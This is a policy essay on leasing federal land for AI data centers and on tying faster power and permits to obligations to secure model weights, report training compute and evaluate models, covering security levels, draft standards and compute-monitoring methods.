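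An AI safety term would be hard to apply here because neither Amentum nor DC BLOX, its digital infrastructure partner according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, is an AI developer. NNSA did not name the company that would train or run models at the site. If the lease covers only the security of the site, that company could rent part of the campus, train a model there and then copy the weights to a poorly guarded data center in another state without anyone breaching the lease. To prevent this, NNSA would need a flow-down clause that passes the safety term from Amentum through any intermediary to the AI developer.

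NNSA can still add a safety obligation, since Amentum is still negotiating. How much it could ask for depends on how much time the site saves the developer. Perkins Coie reports that the department expected data centers on its land to take 6 to 18 months to develop and another one to two years to build. On those estimates, if Amentum signs a lease at the start of 2027, the data center would open between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Even the earlier date is almost three years after NNSA invited bids, and a new data center on private land typically takes two to three years. So *m*, the number of months the government can save a developer, may be small or even negative at Savannah River.

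The comparison is a little unfair to the federal site, because a private project that needs a new grid connection can take much longer than three years. Amentum plans to generate its own power, but a private developer can do that too. Companies also seem willing to build nearby. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, counts 12 projects in the river basin, presumably most of them on private land.

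### Where the sites stand

Progress has been slower than the department hoped, and it has concentrated on the sites where one large developer was ready to invest.

| Site | Land or capacity on offer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | About 44,000 acres | Department expected to pick developers by December 19, 2025, but does not appear to have announced any |
| Oak Ridge | About 245 acres | Department turned down the proposals for now |
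| Paducah | About 785 acres | Department chose Brookfield and NextEra in July 2026 for a 1.8-gigawatt campus |
| Savannah River | 3,103 acres, most of which NNSA does not expect to lease | Amentum negotiating a lease |
| Portsmouth, Ohio (not one of the four) | Plans for 10 gigawatts | SB Energy and SoftBank developing the project; department was still working on the lease in August |

The delay in Idaho is hard to interpret because the department invited later applications on a rolling basis and may still be looking. The selection date comes from McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*.

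Oak Ridge attracted bids, but a department spokesman told Hellbender Press that the department was turning them down for now to complete leases at Portsmouth and Paducah (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, 2026). He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. Oak Ridge has the most detailed published security requirements of the sites but no tenant to apply them to, though there is no evidence that the requirements deterred bidders.

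At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the campus, and the energy company NextEra plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected completion date for construction, four years after the program's original target. The Kentucky Public Service Commission still has to approve the power supply agreement, so a state regulator can delay the project even though it is on federal land.

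Portsmouth is much larger. SB Energy and its Japanese backer, SoftBank, plan 10 gigawatts of data centers and 10 gigawatts of new generation, at least 9.2 of which would burn natural gas. Under a rule like the one at Oak Ridge, the developers would have to show that the venture has majority domestic ownership and control despite SoftBank's backing.

Federal land also appeals to developers because it lets them avoid permitting battles and community backlash, according to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*. Local rules can still apply, however. One of the two areas at Oak Ridge was exempt from local zoning, but the department expected projects in the other to fit the city's industrial zoning rules.

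### Military bases and public land

Executive Order 14318 also directs the Secretary of Defense to lease suitable land on military bases to qualifying projects when he considers it necessary or desirable. In October 2025, the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres at five bases. Leases under the order must support the military's energy, workforce and mission needs, and are subject to "security and force protection considerations".

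Force protection means keeping troops, equipment and bases safe. A base commander might reject Chinese networking equipment near a runway, or require background checks for construction workers, without considering the tenant's AI models. Some of these precautions would also help protect model weights, because a thief would have to get past the base's guards, but they would do little against a remote hacker or an employee who already had access to the weights. The revocation also ended the plan for extra hardware safeguards on these sites.

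The Interior Department manages far more land than the Energy Department, mostly in the West, through its Bureau of Land Management. According to press reports in September 2026, data centers had been proposed on at least 17,600 acres of public land in six Western states. That is less than half the acreage the Energy Department offered in Idaho alone, and these are still only proposals. Acreage is also a poor measure of computing capacity, since power plants and empty land around the buildings can take up much of a site.

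The order directs the Interior Department to consult industry and then offer land, with no safety obligation attached. The department has less experience than the Energy Department with guarding sensitive technology, so it would probably need instructions from the White House or help from CAISI before writing any terms about AI models.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The clearest new condition on federal sites concerns electricity bills. On March 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they require. The administration said the companies would also work with grid operators to provide backup power in emergencies, but none of these promises is a safety obligation.

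The pledge is voluntary, but the Energy Department has extended its terms to companies that did not sign it. Amentum, Brookfield and NextEra were not among the seven signatories, yet the department presented the Savannah River and Paducah projects as consistent with the pledge. Each project includes more generating capacity than its data center needs. This shows that the government can use its land to spread a condition from a few large companies to others.

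Politicians in both parties support conditions of this kind. Data Center Frontier describes a White House request that Congress protect households from higher electricity costs, and a bill with a similar aim from Paul Tonko, a Democratic congressman. Voters see their electricity bills every month, and local opposition to data centers gives companies a reason to show that they are paying their share. Voters would be much less likely to notice the theft of a model, and the companies might not report it.

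Cost alone does not explain why safety obligations are missing. At Portsmouth, SB Energy has committed to covering $4.2 billion of transmission infrastructure, seven times the cost of the $600 million security program in the earlier illustration. But the developer benefits directly from that spending because the project needs the power lines. A security program also has a benefit, since it protects the company's own models, but it does not help the site open sooner.

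The record since July 2025 suggests that some safety obligations would be easier to revive than others. The administration has kept rules against foreign influence and asked for secure data centers for military use, so it might accept a requirement to protect model weights from foreign spies. Making model testing a condition of getting land would be a bigger change, because the administration has so far relied on cooperation between CAISI and developers for testing.

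Reporting may be the easiest place to start. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began three voluntary pilot surveys of data centers that cover server metrics as well as electricity and cooling. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory reporting, and by mid-April Warren's office said the agency was moving toward a compulsory survey. Depending on the questions, the answers could help officials estimate each site's computing capacity, but officials would not learn from them when a company starts a large training run.

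## What would a trade of fast power for security look like?

Since July 2025, the federal government has offered developers land and faster permits while asking very little about how they protect their models. The most detailed plan for requiring more security is Special Compute Zones, which the Institute for Progress published in early 2025, between Biden's order and its revocation. Under the plan, the government would help AI companies build very large data centers quickly, and in return the companies would have to secure their models against a foreign state's best hackers.

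### How the zones would work

A zone is a region where companies could build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of connected computers that can train a single model, and 5 gigawatts was about 50 times the size of the largest AI cluster at the time. Training doesn't have to happen near a model's users, so the Institute would put the zones where power is easiest to supply, such as federal land, nuclear sites or soon-to-close coal plants. Datta (2025), a co-author of the proposal, pointed out in the talk *Compute in America* that the coal plants already have transmission lines.

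The size threshold now looks too high. Of the current projects on Energy Department land, only the 10-gigawatt plan at Portsmouth would qualify. The 1.8-gigawatt project at Paducah would not qualify, though it is nearly as large as the data center Anthropic expected to need for a single training run in 2027.

Much of what the government would offer depends on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defense. Under Title I, the president can require a supplier to fill certain contracts before all its other orders. The Institute would use this for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for components such as the special steel in transformer cores. The turbine maker GE Vernova had reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so a place at the front of its queue could save a developer years.

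Title I doesn't produce more turbines, however, so if a data center moves up the queue, another customer, perhaps a utility trying to meet ordinary demand, has to wait longer. Priority would also be worth little if every data center had it, so the government would have to ration it. A company's security would be one reasonable basis for doing so.

Title III lets the president offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production, and the Institute would attach the security requirements to this support. The Institute also sees Title III as a way around slow permitting. The president can use parts of it "without regard to the limitations of existing law", which might let agencies shorten or skip environmental reviews and override local zoning. The Institute concedes that projects under the act have so far gone through environmental review.

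A developer relying on this reading would take a legal risk. Datta blames much of the delay in permitting on agencies trying to protect their decisions from lawsuits. His example is the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which entered the regulatory process in 2014 and had its first approvals by 2020, but was finished only in 2024 because of litigation. An aggressive use of Title III could be in court for just as long.

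The Institute's safer option is to make wider use of categorical exclusions, which exempt types of action with little environmental impact from detailed review. The Energy Department could exclude early steps such as designing the project and buying materials, then pay out a loan in stages as the project reached milestones. The developer of a small nuclear reactor may now have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before receiving any money from a federal loan.

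In return, the government would require security from the "builders, operators, and users" of the data centers. Including users matters because Biden's lease terms might not have bound an AI developer that rented space from a landlord. The Institute names several federal standards as a baseline but considers them insufficient against the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants the government to help with security. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by Tim Fist on rebuilding.tech, lists some of that help: intelligence officials would advise on threats, screen staff, protect equipment shipments and stage attacks on the data centers to find weaknesses.

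The Institute presented the zones as a fix for Biden's order. It argued that the order had no comprehensive plan for faster permits or scarce equipment, required clean power when gas would have to supply much of the near-term demand, and set security requirements too weak to stop a capable adversary. Trump's order of July 2025 gave developers more of the benefits the Institute wanted to offer them but imposed none of the obligations it wanted in return.

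### Why companies might underspend on security

The Institute justifies rewarding companies for protecting their own property by arguing that AI security suffers from a market failure. AI developers are racing each other, so a company that diverts money and staff to stopping Chinese state hackers risks falling behind rivals that don't. If someone steals its model, the company bears only part of the damage, because the thief can also use the model against the public.

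This adds two terms to the simple bargain described earlier, in which a company accepts duties costing *C* if the government brings switch-on forward by *m* months worth *V* each. Let *b* be what the company itself gains from better security and *L* what it loses by falling behind. Acting alone, it invests only if *b* > *C* + *L*. With the trade, it invests if

*b* + *m* × *V* > *C* + *L*.

Suppose security costs a company $600 million and investing in it means losing another $400 million to rivals, but the company values the protection at only $300 million. It won't invest on its own, even if a theft would cost the public billions. An offer of faster power worth more than $700 million to the company would make the investment worthwhile.

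A law requiring the same security from every developer would fix the problem more directly, since it would mostly eliminate *L*, at least among American rivals. The trade instead compensates the company for *L*. Its practical advantage is that a president could carry it out under existing law, according to the Institute.

As evidence of the market failure, the Institute cites a 2024 report in which the think tank RAND concluded that stopping sophisticated attackers would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be." That supports the claim that companies spend too little, but it doesn't show that racing is the reason. The Institute also argues that private companies lack the expertise to stop the most capable attackers. To the extent that this is the real obstacle, the government could achieve a lot by helping companies without asking for anything in return.

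### What the AI companies proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published infrastructure plans, but neither offers security in exchange for speed. OpenAI proposed "AI Economic Zones" shortly before Trump's second term began, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Anthropic published *Build AI in America* in July 2025.

| Proposal | What government would offer | What companies would give |
|---|---|---|
| Special Compute Zones | Faster permits, loans, priority for scarce equipment | Security against state-backed attackers |
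| AI Economic Zones | Faster state permits and approvals | A share of computing capacity for local startups, businesses and possibly universities |
| *Build AI in America* | Federal land, faster reviews, new transmission lines, help with grid connections | Payment for transmission upgrades, so that other customers don't bear the cost |

OpenAI's zones are a trade that benefits the towns and states hosting the data centers. Sharing computing capacity might well reduce local opposition, but it does nothing to prevent theft, and giving more organizations access to a site could make it slightly harder to secure.

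Anthropic argues that faster construction is itself a matter of national security. In its paper, it asks for cybersecurity rules on imported grid equipment, which could give attackers hidden access, but it does not ask for any security, reporting or evaluation obligations on AI developers.

Anthropic does, however, suggest a use of the Defense Production Act that would make the Institute's trade much stronger. Title I covers services as well as goods, and Anthropic argues that connecting a customer or power plant to the grid is a service. As a last resort, the president could therefore order utilities to make the connections that a frontier training site needs. The aim would be to cut the wait for new power sources from four to six years to two or three. (The paper also mentions emergency orders under the Federal Power Act, but the government would have to renew those every 90 days.)

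If that reading of the law holds up, a president could offer faster grid connections, which Biden's order could not, and reserve them for companies that protect their model weights. That condition would fit the legal argument, because it's hard to claim that a data center is vital to national defense while leaving its contents easy to steal.

### The 2026 proposals

In 2026, members of Congress and the White House proposed several reporting and evaluation measures but kept them separate from access to power and land. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, came closest to combining the two in July. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes two of his bills.

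The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. They would also have to list the model in a public registry. A developer that refused the agency access could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. But the agency could not block a release or make the developer fix a problem.

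Warner's other bill would require data centers with a demand of at least 25 megawatts to disclose their water and electricity use, and would take away a valuable tax break from AI data centers that don't meet a green-building standard. Warner was therefore willing to put conditions on a benefit for data centers, and he could have tied the same tax break to protecting model weights.

The other measures are weaker or less direct. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government testing before release and, according to ENR's *AI Legislation*, expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. Under a House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, licensed outside auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. The draft also calls for studies of how secure model weights and data centers are, according to American Action Forum's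 *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Those studies could at least inform a later condition.

Congress has meanwhile made progress on trading faster approvals for lower household bills. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill would speed up federal approvals for energy and infrastructure projects while making data centers pay for the power and grid upgrades they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The vote only opened debate, but it suggests that a large majority of senators can accept this kind of trade.

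### What is the speed worth?

By the Institute's figures, electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI chip, which helps explain why faster access to power is a better thing to offer an AI company than cheaper power. The Institute put the capital cost of a data center in early 2025 at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Running the chip for a year used about $552 of electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of power would have raised the total annual cost from $11,802 to $12,354, or 4.7%.

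Center for Western Priorities' *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026) cites a more recent figure of $100 billion for the Paducah campus, or about $56 billion per gigawatt. (The Institute's assumptions imply about $51 billion, but they probably understate the power each chip needs, so the match is partly coincidence.) Spread over four years, that is about $14 billion a year. At the Institute's electricity price and 80% utilization, supplying a gigawatt of demand costs about $630 million a year, so doubling the price would add only about 4% to the yearly cost. The Paducah total probably includes buildings and power plants that will outlast the chips, but even if it were spread over six years, the same doubling would add only about 6%.

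Companies behave as if they care more about getting power than about its price. The Institute cites Microsoft, which agreed to pay above-market prices for 20 years of output from a restarted nuclear plant at Three Mile Island.

The value of starting a year earlier depends on what would happen to the chips during the delay. If the company has already bought them and they would sit idle, it loses a quarter of their useful life, worth up to $14 billion per gigawatt. A company that sees the delay coming can order its chips later and lose only the profit it would have made that year. If profit is 20% of annual costs, that is about $2.9 billion, or roughly $240 million a month, compared with the $200 million used in the earlier illustration.

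The cost of strong security is much harder to estimate, so the table below uses three assumptions. The lowest is the $600 million program from the earlier illustration. The middle one adds 5% to the capital cost. The highest also assumes that security rules slow the work enough to waste 5% of the campus's output for four years. The table leaves out *b* and *L*.

| Assumed cost of security per gigawatt | Time saved to break even, chips sitting idle | Time saved to break even, chips ordered later |
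|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | 2 weeks | 2.5 months |
| $2.8 billion | 2.5 months | 12 months |
| $5.7 billion | 5 months | 24 months |

A company with a warehouse full of chips should accept almost any of these deals, but one planning a new site should be more selective. At the highest cost, the deal would be worthwhile for that company only if the government saved it two years. These estimates leave out what a developer might gain by training a leading model before its rivals, which could be worth far more than a year's ordinary profit.

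It is unclear whether the government can save anyone a year. Bazilian and Owens (2026) conclude from the early record, in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, that a federal site can remove one bottleneck, but leasing, environmental review, power, grid connection and financing remain. That is consistent with Savannah River, where the time saved may be close to zero. The Institute's package would probably save more time because it also covers equipment and finance.

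### Objections to the trade

The security conditions could use up the time that developers would save by getting power sooner. An article in C3 News Magazine supports Special Compute Zones on Energy Department land but argues that other priorities should be "subsidiary to speed-to-power". It proposes paying developers for reaching power milestones. The concern about delay is reasonable, given the figures above. If background checks delayed a one-gigawatt campus by three months while its chips sat idle, that could cost about $3.5 billion, more than the middle estimate for the entire security program.

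Proponents mainly reply that the government should bring its own staff and expertise, so that companies don't have to wait for a clearance or guess what a standard means. The Institute for Progress (2025) also proposed a pilot data center with very high security in its advice on the White House's AI Action Plan. A pilot would help show which measures cause delays before they hold up a $56 billion campus. The proponents' reply depends on agencies having enough people to do the screening, and a slow federal clearance office would make delays worse.

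Another problem is that companies can choose whether to join. Those that already have good security would sign up because meeting the conditions would cost them little, while those with poor security, or with plans to publish their weights, would build elsewhere. The government could then give scarce turbines and loans to companies that would have protected their models anyway.

The Institute's reply is essentially that AI companies would accept the offer because faster access to energy is the most valuable thing the United States can give them. The small number of frontier developers also helps. Anthropic expected a handful of American companies to need 20 to 25 gigawatts in total for frontier training by 2028, which would fit into four or five zones. But the trade works only if developers can't get the same benefits without conditions, as they now can with faster federal permits. The government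 would therefore have to reserve something important for the zones, such as priority under the Defense Production Act.

The most basic objection is that securing a model doesn't make it safe. A company could secure its weights and still sell access to a model that helps customers attack a power grid, or that acts against its users' instructions. The Institute doesn't claim otherwise, and its advice on the Action Plan treated testing for national-security risks as a separate program, alongside research into how models work internally. The security conditions would not require a company to take part in either.

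Proponents can fairly answer that security comes first, because testing a model and adding safeguards achieve much less if a thief can run a copy without the safeguards. Fist adds that developing frontier models in the United States gives the country the option of withholding them from adversaries. The harder problem is that the government would be speeding up AI development in exchange for security. The Institute sees faster development as a benefit, but someone who thinks the technology is already moving too fast to control would see it as a major drawback.

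### Halting construction until safety laws pass

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would reverse the bargain by stopping all data centers until Congress passes protections. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes the plan as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

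The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would cover any data center that develops or runs AI models "at scale", with no minimum size. It would also cover any data center above 20 megawatts that either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, whether or not it runs AI. Construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed", so work already under way would have to stop. Existing data centers could keep running, but replacing old chips with better ones might count as an upgrade.

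The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws that ensured all of the following and expressly lifted it:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective.
- Workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, and they receive no subsidies.
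- Affected communities can reject a data center, and those that go ahead create union jobs.

Approval before release is a much stronger evaluation obligation than anything in Biden's order, which attached no consequences to a bad test result. But none of the conditions requires companies to protect model weights. The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, resources, pollution and jobs, but the reports would not have to cover training runs.

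A company in a Special Compute Zone can get faster access by improving its security, whereas under the moratorium even the safest company has to wait for Congress. The industry would have a strong reason to lobby for a law that ended the pause, but not necessarily for one that met the conditions. A later majority in Congress could repeal the moratorium without requiring any safety review.

Warner called the idea of a moratorium "idiocy" because it would let China move faster, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). The bill tries to address foreign competition by banning exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale training, to any country without comparable laws. That could slow down countries that depend on American chips, but it would not stop China from building data centers with its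 own. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

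## Which safety obligations can attach to a building?

A lease can contain almost any promise, including one about what the tenant does in another state. The site gives officials a place to check compliance. On a visit, they can inspect the walls, cables, chips and meters, but they learn little about a model that the tenant trained in one building, tested in a second and now serves from twenty others. Security obligations are therefore best suited to a building, reporting obligations are partly suited, and evaluation obligations are least suited.

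### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report on model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced a five-level security scale that many later works have adopted. Each level describes the attackers a company's defenses should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
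| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A building can drop to a lower security level even if nothing about it changes, because attackers improve. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's later proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, warned that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources of their own. A lease that names a level therefore requires more of the tenant each year, while one that lists specific measures keeps the same requirements until someone amends it.

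Up to about SL3, much of the work concerns software and organization. A company keeps fewer copies of its weights, gives fewer people access to them, and hardens the programs that use them. It can do most of this in an existing building.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), by contrast, concentrates on measures that a company has to plan years ahead. A nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers published this first draft of the standard in March 2026.

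The building would follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Those rules call for filtered power lines, double-door entrances that stop one person from following another inside, and shielding against radio signals that leak from equipment. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding.

The network would have no connection to the internet. Within it, the weights would sit in a "weight enclave", a smaller zone that runs only approved code and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works because weights are large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes them as terabyte-scale files, which nobody can memorize and are hard to move covertly. A thief with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy one terabyte in 80 seconds. Over a link physically limited to one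 megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days, even if the thief had defeated every other defense.

Chips are harder for a landlord to specify. The draft calls for accelerators that decrypt weights only inside the chip and block the host computer's access. Current products don't meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of this protection. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

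The draft sets five tiers of vetting for staff. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and sensitive operations would require two people. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that private companies can vet people well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, and they think the government may have to help.

### What to settle before construction

A government that wants SL5 at a site doesn't have to require all of it on opening day. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the slow parts are already in place. The lease could therefore require an SL5-ready building first:

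- walls, shielding and entrances that meet the ICD 705 rules, with protected and unprotected areas laid out separately;
- cable routes and network hardware that allow a physical limit on outgoing data;
- chips with the necessary security features, or a purchasing plan that gets them into the building by a set date;
- a vetting process that starts well before the staff do.

Signed code, monitoring and rules on approval authority can come later. Amentum is still negotiating its lease at Savannah River, so NNSA could ask for the first two items there. The third will be difficult until someone names the company whose chips will fill the building.

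The full standard also greatly restricts how a site can operate, because a network cut off from the internet can't serve the public. The draft is for developing models and using them internally, and its main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research. Training and inference both need direct access to the weights, so on a training campus the enclave would contain most of the chips. An enclave must stay within one facility, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to spread a training run across several sites.

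RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for serving models under similar protection, using one-way data links and strictly separated systems. According to the paper, companies could build it today with proven technology. The paper recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity and fixed software would make it impractical for most other uses. A lease for a commercial campus would probably have to require something nearer SL3 in the parts that serve customers and limit SL5 to the parts that hold unreleased models.

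Even SL5 protects only some of what a thief might want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that make a model better. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation. Much of it is in offices, often far from any data center, so a site condition would leave most of it exposed.

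### Which standards could a lease cite?

Lease drafters usually prefer a published standard to a list of their own, because it gives both sides something to test against. The Institute for Progress named several that its zones should require. Four of them do most of the work:

- NIST SP 800-53 is a large catalog of security and privacy measures for information systems, from which organizations pick a set that suits their risks.
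- FedRAMP High, which Biden's order also used, is a set picked from that catalog for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data.
- NIST SP 800-171 protects "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings for a weapon, on the computers of private contractors.
- CMMC Level 3 is the top level of the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors. It checks that they meet SP 800-171 plus extra requirements against state-sponsored hackers.

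The Institute reasonably treats these as only a baseline. All four deal mainly with sensitive but unclassified information in ordinary computer systems. None was written to protect a file that attackers would go to almost any length to steal and that thousands of chips have to read all day. A tenant could hold every certificate on the list and still have no physical limit on outgoing data, or use accelerators that trust a compromised host.

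The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) makes a similar case, treating frontier training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. The government has begun to respond with NIST's draft SP 800-239, which implements the AI Action Plan's call for new standards. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft's analysis of the threats to AI data centers and the gaps in their security. Speakers at a NIST workshop (2026) were due to present both the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

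The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, so it lists only what a company must do differently from that catalog. That should make it easier to put into a contract. A lease signed now could require FedRAMP High from the start and adoption of a named AI standard within, say, a year of its final version. The tenant would be agreeing to costs it can't yet estimate, the same problem bidders had under Biden's order. A cost cap, or a right to propose equivalent measures, would make the clause easier to accept.

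### What an electricity meter can reveal

Reporting obligations can attach to a site when they concern the site itself. A landlord or utility can require an operator to report how many chips it has installed, and can compare that number with the site's metered electricity use.

A data center can't run more chips than its power supply allows. If *P* is the site's power and *p* is the power that each chip needs, including cooling and other overheads, the site can run at most *P*/*p* chips. If each chip can perform *r* operations per second, the most that the site can do in *t* seconds is

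(*P* / *p*) × *r* × *t*.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 1 kilowatt per chip. (The Institute for Progress uses a slightly lower figure, 700 watts for the chip plus 25% for overheads.) Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 1 kilowatt per chip, a 50-megawatt site could run about 50,000 H100s, which could perform at most 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A more realistic total is 1.2 to 1.5 × 10^26, because real training runs spend a lot of time moving data between chips and often achieve only 30% to 40% of the rated speed.

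The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days. The power it needs is

*P* = 10^26 × *p* / (*r* × *u* × *t*),

where *u* is the share of the rated speed that it achieves and *t* is 7.8 million seconds.

| Chip and assumed power per chip | Share of rated speed | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 1 kW | 40% | 32,500 | 33 MW |
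| H100, 1 kW | 30% | 43,300 | 43 MW |
| H100, 1.4 kW | 30% | 43,300 | 61 MW |
| B200, 2 kW | 30% | 19,100 | 38 MW |

The central estimate is roughly 30 to 45 megawatts. The third row is a pessimistic case in which the rest of the server uses much more power. The last row uses a newer Nvidia chip, rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, and the total falls back below 50 megawatts even with a generous allowance for overheads. A company willing to wait 180 days would need half as much power in every row.

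Officials can use a site's electricity meter to estimate only the maximum amount of computing it could be doing. That maximum rises whenever the operator swaps old chips for better ones, so officials also need a chip inventory. They need readings from on-site power plants too, because a utility's meter misses electricity generated and used on site. They also can't tell from total power use what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys monitoring methods and notes that climate simulations and other heavy computing can look much like AI training on a power meter, and that no published study measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

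Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model by combining power data with more detailed measurements, such as network traffic and chip activity. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who were.

### Frontier models below the large-load line

The 10^26 example has since become much less hypothetical. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification that the figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, and saw this as bad news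 for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

On the estimates above, a building that draws less than 50 megawatts could have trained most of that year's Claude models in three months. It would have fallen below the 75-megawatt threshold in Texas, the 100-megawatt threshold in Trump's permitting order and the federal threshold for a large load. Warner's disclosure bill, which starts at 25 megawatts, would have covered it. The 5-gigawatt minimum for a Special Compute Zone is more than a hundred times the building's draw, so it would not catch every such run.

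Critics of fixed thresholds usually worry that they will become too low. Ansari makes that point about the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, while the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a threshold can also be too high, if better methods let a company reach the frontier with less computing. A threshold based on megawatts has the further weakness that chips keep getting more efficient.

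Lowering the threshold to 20 megawatts would cover more training sites, but also many ordinary data centers unrelated to frontier AI. That would be tolerable if operators only had to file a short form about installed chips, but hard to justify if they had to build shielded walls and run background checks. Biden's definition, which set no minimum size, is better suited to this problem.

A size threshold is still a decent way to find frontier developers, though it is a poor way to find every building where they might train a model. These companies also need computing power for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. They will therefore probably keep applying for very large grid connections.

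### Reports on training runs

A duty to report capacity is easier to attach to a site than a duty to report training runs. A gigawatt campus with a million H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about three days. A quarterly electricity total would not reveal that run, so officials would need records of what the chips did.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method, called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of the work its chips perform. Inspectors check parts of the register, for example by rerunning some of the recorded work in a data center that both sides trust, and then assess whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. The method was designed for treaties between rival states, but a landlord with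 a right of inspection could use a simpler version. Much of the necessary data already exists, since cloud companies record chip-hours, chip types and network traffic for billing.

However, the register covers only the computing done at that site. If a company runs a third of a training job at each of three sites, each operator can truthfully report a run below the threshold, and only the developer can add up the total. A developer could split a job on purpose to stay below the threshold, but it could also do so for ordinary engineering reasons.

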